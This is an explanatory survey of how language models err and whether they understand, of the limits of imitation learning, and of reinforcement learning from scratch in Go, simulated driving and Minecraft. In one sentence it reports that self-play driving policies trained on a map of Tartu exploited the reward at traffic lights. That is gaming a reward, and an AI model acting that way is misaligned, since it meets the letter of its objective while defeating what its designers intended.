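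In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did far better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. The additional training had reduced the effect of probability, but o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens in such cases. Those tests don't measure how large the effect is in the models of 2026.

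In another well-known mistake, several chatbots in 2024 judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decimal 9.9 is larger, but 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions, chapter numbers and dates. Transluce, a research organisation, examined Llama 3.1 8B on a nearly identical question and found activity in neurons associated with dates and Bible verses. Suppressing those neurons made the model answer correctly more often.

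Models also contradict themselves, for example by giving a false answer and then rejecting it when asked whether it is true. A possible cause, discussed by Keller and Eisenmann, is that later layers can produce a wrong answer even when the network contains the information needed for a correct one. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found such information in the middle of Llama 3 8B, where a simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

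Some researchers interpret such errors as failures of execution, in which the model has the right procedure but something interferes with it, as when a tired person who can add makes a mistake. The Llama experiments support this, since suppressing the interference helped. So do results from a test in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, recounts that versions of GPT-2 scored below chance on such sentences, on which people do better. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. A larger model, Chinchilla, matched or beat people when it was given two examples first.

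Another interpretation is that the errors come from a process unlike human reasoning. The cipher results fit this better, because the mistakes depend on how common the answer is in text, not on how hard the procedure is. If the model were applying a rule and making occasional mistakes, it should make about as many on common messages as on uncommon ones. However, people also use expectations when they read, which is why proofreaders miss errors in familiar phrases. The difference may therefore be one of degree, with the model relying on what is probable even in tasks where a person would ignore it.

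A third possibility is that the model lacks a piece of knowledge. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate, but it often predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no grasp of other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report that, in later research, many of these errors disappeared when the prompt explained that a transparent bag lets the person see the popcorn. The model could reason about beliefs but had failed to infer what the person would see.

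### Superficial statistics or understanding

These findings feed a larger dispute about whether language models understand anything. On the sceptical view, a model only records which words tend to follow which, on an enormous scale. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of models' internals have made this hard to believe. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

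- A model has concepts if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
- It understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes.
- It understands a principle if it replaces many memorised facts with one compact rule. Some small networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start solving new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside.

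Beckmann and Queloz argue that models differ from humans in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel, such as the two addition paths, and that simple word statistics continue to operate beside the more sophisticated mechanisms. A model could therefore understand a principle without thinking like a person, by using a rule that no person uses.

Lappin, a computational linguist, puts more weight on the differences. He accepts that models match or surpass people on many linguistic tasks and do more than return their training data, but argues that they process language differently from people. His best evidence comes from ratings of how natural sentences sound. When people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, but seeing a picture first hardly changes them in this way. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings moved towards the middle after pictures too. Lappin's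 explanation is that people filter out an irrelevant picture to save limited memory and attention, whereas a model keeps everything in its context. The best model's ratings in the same study correlated with people's at up to 0.89, so models' ratings can correlate very highly with people's even when the two use context in systematically different ways.

Lappin also argues that models rely on pattern recognition and reason poorly outside familiar domains. This part of his case is weaker because much of it rests on older models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal standard on new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved considerably since then. But this progress doesn't refute his claim that models process information differently from people, because a model could do so and still reason well.

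Keller and Eisenmann object to two common arguments against machine understanding. The first is that a simple training objective implies simple processing. They reply that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The second is that thought is all or nothing, so if models fail at any task people can do, they lack the ability altogether. Keller and Eisenmann respond that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people, and that critics can't count the failures while dismissing every success as memorisation.

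Like Lappin, Keller and Eisenmann reject the idea that models merely repeat text, and they think models differ from people in important ways. The three disagree mainly about what a failure proves. Keller and Eisenmann are right that one failure can't rule out an ability, as the transparent bag and the distant verbs both illustrate. But their argument supports only the possibility that models understand, not the claim that they understand in a human way. Showing that would require comparing the steps models and people take on each task. The few available traces are mixed. The model found Austin much as a person might, but it added 36 and 59 by a method that people don't teach.

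## How far imitation alone can go

A system that only imitates people could perform worse than they do if small mistakes add up over a long task. Even if it avoids that, it might never do better than the people it copies, and it might stop learning when its training ends.

### How mistakes compound

Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If the car makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, it has no example to copy and will probably make another error.

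Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Consider a task with $T$ steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. In the situations that the demonstrator visits, the learner chooses the wrong action with average probability $\epsilon$. The probability that it makes any mistake during the task is then at most $\epsilon T$. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went and everything afterwards goes wrong too, which costs at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

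$$\epsilon T \times T = \epsilon T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 10. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the bound would be $\epsilon T$, or 0.1. Doubling the task's length raises the first bound to 40 and the second only to 0.2.

Some problems reach the worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a better bound for problems where the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. If recovery adds at most $u$ to the total loss, the learner's extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ is now the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of those.

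They tested this in a racing game with a track that floats in space. When the learner trained only on a human player's laps, more laps did not reduce how often its kart fell off, because the laps were very similar. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive while the human supplies the correct steering for each moment. It adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off.

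In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration showed how to get free. As before, more demonstrations didn't help, and DAgger did much better.

DAgger needs a demonstrator throughout training. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the situations its own actions lead to, but it needs a reward instead of a demonstrator.

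### When imitation avoids compounding

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that imitation can avoid this growth without any corrections if it uses the log loss, which is the next-token loss applied to actions. Summed over a demonstration, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits complete sequences, which limits the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run.

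It doesn't matter whether one measures that probability on the demonstrator's runs or the learner's, because both visit the same situations until their first disagreement. For a learner choosing among $|\Pi|$ possible policies after $n$ demonstrations, the loss of reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear.

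This is compatible with the earlier bound, which treats the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, as given, because here $\epsilon$ falls as the demonstrations get longer. Suppose the demonstrations are enough to limit the chance of any departure to 10%. In a task of 100 steps, $\epsilon$ is then about 0.001 and the bound is 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost. In a task of 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0001 and the bound is 100, still a tenth.

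The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has its own parameters, a longer task requires more demonstrations.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1, the possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.
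- The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, models trained to imitate a simulated walking figure and an Atari player lost no more reward on longer tasks than on shorter ones, after adjusting for the total available. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. The demonstrators were neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture, so the first condition held by design.

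The guarantee doesn't hold for human text, which no network can model exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't represent their source. Even if some available model comes close to the source, next-token training can choose another model whose error exceeds the closer model's by a factor that grows with the length of the text. The paper proves that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness. These are worst-case results, so they show that the guarantee can fail for language models but not how much it fails in practice.

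Robots face a harder problem, because their actions are continuous. A learner can copy a word exactly, but its copy of a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which such errors grow exponentially, even though disturbances to the system would die out if the robot did nothing. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The demonstrations in these tasks are consistent with two different systems, and a simple policy that imitates them well makes one of the two unstable. If the system is unstable to begin with, errors on some tasks grow exponentially for every method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations.

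Better demonstrations can keep small errors from compounding. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements helps, because the recordings then include recoveries from small errors. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult an expert. They also proved that in stable systems it is enough for the robot to choose several actions at a time and carry them out before looking again, which is called *action chunking*.

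Compounding error is therefore a serious problem for imitation from a few perfect demonstrations, but not a general limit on imitation. Human writing contains many corrections and changes of mind, which may give language models some of the examples of recovering from mistakes that the racing laps lacked.

### Outperforming every demonstrator

An imitator can also become more skilled than anyone it copies. Suppose that in some chess position, many players each choose the best move 40% of the time and each of ten bad moves 6% of the time. A model that samples from these frequencies also chooses the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always takes the most likely move chooses it every time.

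Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that lowering the temperature in this way amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. They also proved that in their setting the model can't beat the best demonstrator unless the temperature is lowered, because its unaltered predictions only average what the demonstrators do. The vote can succeed even if each demonstrator is good at something different. If one player knows openings and guesses in endgames, and another does the reverse, their guesses are scattered across many moves, so the good move still gets the most votes.

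"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested whether a model can play better chess than the people it imitates. It trained small transformers on the text of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating, and received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. Each model's strength was measured in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, so that the models almost always chose the move they rated most probable, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data.

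The first model improved mainly by avoiding blunders in a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 points in some. At the lower temperature, it also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

The third model probably failed because stronger players make more similar choices. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes. They think the gap between 1500 and 2000 is different, because a player rated 1500 also lacks knowledge, which voting can't supply.

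Voting makes a model worse when most of the demonstrators make the same error. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that samples from their moves will find the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move will fall for the trap every time. Similarly, a language model that always gives the most common answer will repeat a common misconception more consistently than people do.

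The experiment used small models from 2024, so its ratings don't indicate how strong current ones are. It still shows that imitators can beat their teachers. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. For that, a model would have to combine what it has copied in new ways or learn something that no demonstrator knew.

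### Whether copying a learner teaches learning

People can learn things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes argued in 2026 that imitation can't transfer this ability, because copying what a learner does is different from copying how it learns. He and Cole Wyeth, another writer on AI safety, discussed the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In the example, researchers train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500 and record its play at every stage. They then train a transformer on these records and freeze the transformer's weights. The question is whether the transformer could continue the improvement to 3500 by itself.

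Byrnes thinks a frozen transformer could not imitate AlphaZero's learning. AlphaZero improved because an algorithm changed its weights after each batch of games, with each change building on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within its activations. An ideal predictor with unlimited computation could search every possible program and find AlphaZero's learning algorithm, but a real transformer can only find the closest match among the computations it can perform. In Byrnes's view, the only practical way to know what millions of learning steps would produce is to run them, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

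Byrnes applies the same reasoning to science. People sealed in a building for a hundred years would probably come out with new fields of knowledge, but he expects that a sealed group of language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows were. He grants that models can combine familiar ideas in new ways and imitate what a person works out in a minute. But he doubts that a model could understand and extend a truly new science from a textbook, because each concept depends on others that its weights don't contain.

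The writer gwern replied that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in text. A few hundred tokens can describe a Go position and estimate how good each move is. The model could write out 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, use the resulting 196 positions to improve its estimates, and train on the improved estimates. Byrnes did not dispute that this could work. But the method updates the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a frozen imitator can keep learning.

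Wyeth also objected that a good enough imitation of a person would learn as that person does, so imitation could train a system to run a learning algorithm, including one that changes the system's own weights. Byrnes accepted that this is possible in principle if designers start with a family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that matches the person. Wyeth accepted that the designers would first need a very good method of continual learning. They still disagree about how hard it is to get such a method. Wyeth leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, may be enough.

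Other critics doubt that the weights need to change. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another. But it can take many more steps by writing down a conclusion and reading it back. One commenter argued that a model could develop new concepts this way, using its notes and stored activations in place of new weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, likewise argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

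Byrnes answers that notes are just more text. If a model can't understand a textbook on eigenvectors, it won't understand its own notes on them either, because it reads both with the same weights. But a model could write many explanations and keep the ones it can use. The commenter who defended notes suggested that reinforcement learning would teach models to write useful ones, and agreed that current models would fail at a subject as new to them as the one Byrnes imagines. That reply supports the idea that language models can keep learning, but not that imitation alone can give them that ability.

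There is little direct evidence of how far imitation alone can go. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method of choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and found that the network kept learning until round 100. This shows that imitation can transfer a simple learning rule, but this rule only requires a running tally of each machine's payouts. In research on *algorithm distillation*, transformers train on records of other systems learning. Byrnes objects that the transformers may simply have copied the good strategies those systems eventually found. A fairer test would leave out the later part of each record and check whether the transformers still improve beyond what they saw.

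Byrnes suggests removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. Researchers would then give the model textbooks on the subject and ask it questions that go beyond the textbooks. According to Byrnes, nobody has tried this.

Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not produced useful new concepts. That evidence is now weaker, because AI systems proved several famous conjectures in late 2026. But developers had also trained those systems by reinforcement learning, so the proofs don't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

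## Games and simulators where reward alone was enough

The board game Go is the clearest test of whether a system needs imitation to become skilled, because DeepMind, a Google laboratory, built one Go program using human games and a later one without any. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, each trying to control more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can search every possible game.

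### AlphaGo began with human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained the first version, AlphaGo, in three stages:

1. A network learned by imitation to predict the moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human move in new games 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.
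2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. A policy-gradient method made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A second network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through continuations. The search worked better with candidate moves from the imitation network, although the reinforcement-trained network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in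 March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

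1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
2. A search tries out continuations, using the network to judge the positions it reaches. It usually finds better moves than the network proposed.
3. The program plays the moves favoured by the search, for both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to those of the search and its estimates move closer to the actual results.

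The search consists of 1,600 simulated continuations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. At each position in a continuation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimated result after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave that move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it so far, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

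Suppose only two moves are possible, and the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 90 times with an average result of 0.1, and B 10 times with an average of 0.3. With $c = 1$, A scores 0.1 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39, so the search tries B next. If B accounts for 1,200 of the full 1,600 simulations, its search probability is 75%. Training then raises the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%, and the next search starts from a better proposal.

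Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the training loss for a position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ the network's estimate, $\pi_a$ the search's probability for each move and $p_a$ the network's. The second part is the same kind of loss that language models minimise in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by predicting a demonstrator's moves, but the demonstrator is its own search, which gets stronger as the network does.

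The loop can start from random play because, even before the network has learned anything, the rules determine the winner of every finished game, and the program can exactly score any simulated continuation that reaches the end. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the network's proposals and, for the first 30 moves, chooses moves in proportion to their search probabilities. A new version of the network replaces the best version so far in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

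### The self-taught network against the human-trained one

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72. AlphaGo Lee had taken several months to train.

The 100–0 score is poor evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same self-play games, and two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

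A fairer comparison used a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict human moves on KGS. It set a new record for predicting the moves in that collection, at 60.4%. The researchers also tested the networks on professional games that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
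| Self-taught | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, larger | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training and became much stronger. It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained one did, but in the paper's table that network has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177 for the smaller self-taught network.

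This comparison is between imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't test whether human games help as a starting point. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. The larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed input features, so we can't conclude from this result that starting with human games made it weaker.

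In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) argue that the new method is more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. Master's 60–0 record in online games against top professionals counts against part of this explanation, because it shows that a program that starts with human games can still far exceed human players if reinforcement learning follows. The experiments do show that human games were unnecessary for reaching that level.

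### How human the self-taught play was

AlphaGo Zero also serves as a control for resemblance. It never saw a human game, so any similarity to human play must come from the game itself. The smaller network's first choice matched the professional's move 49% of the time. Some of these were probably moves any strong player would find, since many situations in Go have only one good reply.

The program also rediscovered much of what people know about the game. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. During training it found five corner sequences that are common in professional play. It later dropped some familiar sequences. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most was one that professionals often use, but it eventually preferred a previously unknown variation.

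AlphaGo Zero learned some Go concepts in a different order from humans. Human beginners learn early about *ladders*, in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones as the other player extends it across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. Ladders may seem simple to people because they can see the pattern and imagine how it continues.

DeepMind then used the same approach for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which also starts with random weights and learns from the results of its own games, now including draws. Chess players have names for many features of a position, and in 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether simple statistical models could predict these features from AlphaZero's activations. They found that many human chess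 concepts emerged during training. AlphaZero therefore came to resemble human players in what it represents without imitating them, though not necessarily in how it computes.

AlphaZero also seems to have learned chess concepts that people didn't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from the network and showed positions illustrating them to four top grandmasters. All four became better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to measure how much the concepts help, and the researchers taught only some of the concepts, so AlphaZero may have others that people can't learn. But the result is evidence against the idea that a system trained without human examples must work in ways that people can't understand.

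### Driving without human drivers

Driving differs from Go because a car shares the road with others who mostly aren't trying to beat it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries.

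Each road user received a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and crossing a stop line at a red light, along with several smaller terms. The simulator varied the weights of most terms at random, so some drivers were cautious, some tended to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic. Each driver could see the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or weights, so the policy had to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

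A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of under $5 per million km, that is less than $8,000. The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by others:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
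| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues constructed one from its measures of progress, collisions and leaving the road. The best earlier system had learned by copying human drivers. It collided in 4.6% of scenarios, compared with 0.4% for the Gigaflow policy, but it stayed closer to where the recorded human had driven, with an average distance of 2.3 metres against 5.9. In Go, the system trained on human data was also better at predicting people, although the self-taught one played better.

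Another test measured how realistic the driving was. Recordings of real traffic scored 0.72, the best imitation-based system listed scored 0.66, the Gigaflow policy scored 0.62, and vehicles that never moved scored 0.50. The policy beat several systems trained on human data, but the high score for stationary vehicles makes its 0.62 less impressive. Compared with the imitation-based systems, the policy did worst at matching human speeds.

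The evidence comes entirely from simulation, and the policy received the positions of other road users directly instead of detecting them in camera images. In nuPlan and Waymax, simple rules controlled the other vehicles. The paper reports more than 3 million km between incidents, but in that test copies of the same policy drove every car, with settings that favoured safety, so the figure can't be compared with human accident rates on real roads.

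A later attempt was less successful. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained only on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. The policies crossed intersections without collisions in the researchers' own scenarios but fell short of Gigaflow on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, relied too much on other cars to give way, and exploited the reward at traffic lights. Self-play can produce good driving, but the result depends on the details of the reward and training.

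### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, a player has to complete a long chain of steps to get a diamond. The player uses wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone to make a stone pickaxe, and then mines iron to make the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. A player who pressed buttons at random would almost never get a diamond.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. DreamerV3 uses its own play to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. The policy then trains on these predictions, so it needs less play in the real game. The researchers did not tune the algorithm for Minecraft, and the same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks.

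The reward did contain knowledge about Minecraft, since the agent was rewarded the first time it obtained each important item on the way to a diamond, beginning with a log. Random behaviour will sometimes produce a log, and an agent that has learned to collect logs is much more likely to make a crafting table by chance. The researchers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that tries actions at random rarely keeps hitting the same block long enough to break it.

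*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) calls Dreamer 4, a newer version, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded experience, without playing the game during training. According to Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024, later updated), its world model learned from 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, and its policy began with imitation before reinforcement learning inside the world model. The recordings replaced the practice in the game that had let DreamerV3 learn without human data.

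### Conditions for learning from scratch

These successes depended on simulators that took little computation to run. AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. After 100 million steps of experience, Gigaflow's simulated drivers still left their lanes and crashed, and many of the harder skills appeared only after 100 billion to a trillion steps. However, *CaRL* (2025) reports a nuPlan score of 93.1, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth as many steps. Its simulator was slower, so the total computation was similar.

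The reward also has to be clear. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and a program can't earn the reward without winning. Driving has no agreed score. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations. So Gigaflow's designers had to decide what good driving was before the policy could learn it.

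Random behaviour must also sometimes earn a reward, as it did in the two-move puzzle but almost never would in a twenty-move version. In Go, one side wins even when both play at random. Gigaflow added waypoints to some routes and a small reward for moving forward along the road, which sped up early learning. The rewards for wood and simple tools did the same in Minecraft.

In Go and driving, the other players were copies of the learner, so they were always about as strong as it was, and the games got harder as it improved. A beginner who played only against champions would always lose and learn little from the results. Minecraft had no opponents, but the sequence of items also led from easy tasks to hard ones.

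Training a model against copies of itself works best when one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Drivers, however, also have to coordinate, and copies of one policy can settle on habits that work among themselves but not with people.

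### Where human knowledge still entered

All of these systems learned with human help. Silver and colleagues report giving AlphaGo Zero the rules, a method of scoring finished games, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The rules mattered most because they let the program simulate any sequence of moves perfectly. They are a human invention, but they contain no advice on how to play well.

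In driving, designers put much more of their own knowledge into the training. Gigaflow's reward had nine terms, including ones for staying in the lane, braking gently and not reversing. The simulator supplied maps and the distance to the destination along different roads. The designers also kept red lights to ten seconds or less, because a policy that gives early rewards more weight than late ones might otherwise learn to run the light instead of waiting. *TerraZero* (2026) also trains without human demonstrations, but on the road layouts of four real cities.

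A reward term can thus teach some of what a demonstration teaches. For example, a policy can learn to drive on the correct side of the road from recordings of people driving or from a penalty for being on the wrong side. Cornelisse and colleagues compared the two sources by removing most of the reward terms. Their self-play policy earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among cars replaying recorded human journeys, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. They then trained a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it, which cut the rate to 0.7%. A system that learned mainly by imitation from 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

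## Tasks where reward alone fails and human data fills the gap

A learner may need human data for two reasons. Rewards can be so rare that it never finds one, or it can earn plenty of reward by acting in ways that work with copies of itself but not with people, which is a risk when it learns to drive through self-play. More computation can in principle solve the problem of rare rewards, but the learner still needs human data to find out which of several workable habits people have adopted.

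### The cost of a rare reward

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Until then every reward is zero, so the policy-gradient update is also zero and the weights don't change.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. A learner that picks tokens at random writes that answer with probability

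$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-94}$$

No computer could make enough attempts. Most questions have many acceptable answers, but even if $10^{20}$ different wordings counted as correct, the probability would only rise to $10^{-74}$. A pretrained model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries gets its first reward after about 1,000 attempts. Training on that reward makes the answer more likely, so the next success usually comes sooner.

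Random guessing needs far fewer tries when partial progress is rewarded. If a program rewarded each correct token in turn, guessing would take about 50,000 tries per token, or about a million for a 20-token answer. But whoever wrote that program would already have to know the answer, or at least how to recognise a good beginning.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado (2025) built a small example of this problem. Agents had to visit the lower right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and then the upper left corner. They received a reward of 1 for doing both and nothing otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, some agents learned to imitate a scripted agent that wandered between the two corners. The script output the letter A when it set off for the lower right and B when it set off for the upper left. The letters had no effect on the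 grid.

Agents that started from random weights never learned the task. Both kinds of pretrained agent did, and those that could output letters learned much faster. After training, an agent with letters would output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. An agent without letters had to trigger the habits it had copied in some other way. For example, after two or three moves down, it tended to continue to the lower right corner.

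In Hanna and Corrado's analysis, a step like outputting a letter helps the search if the probability of taking it, times the probability of then succeeding, exceeds the probability of succeeding without it. If an agent outputs the letter 10% of the time and then succeeds in 5% of those attempts, it succeeds this way 0.5% of the time. That is an improvement if it would otherwise succeed 0.1% of the time.

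A script produced the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that a learner can need existing behaviour to build on, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has to be human. For language tasks, human text is the obvious source.

### How the base model's coverage sets the cost

A base model has good *coverage* of a task if it gives enough probability to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this by the largest value, over all prompts $x$ and answers $y$, of the ratio

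$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the best policy gives an answer a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 0.05%, the ratio is 1,000. $C$ is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one appears, so a lower $C$ means better coverage.

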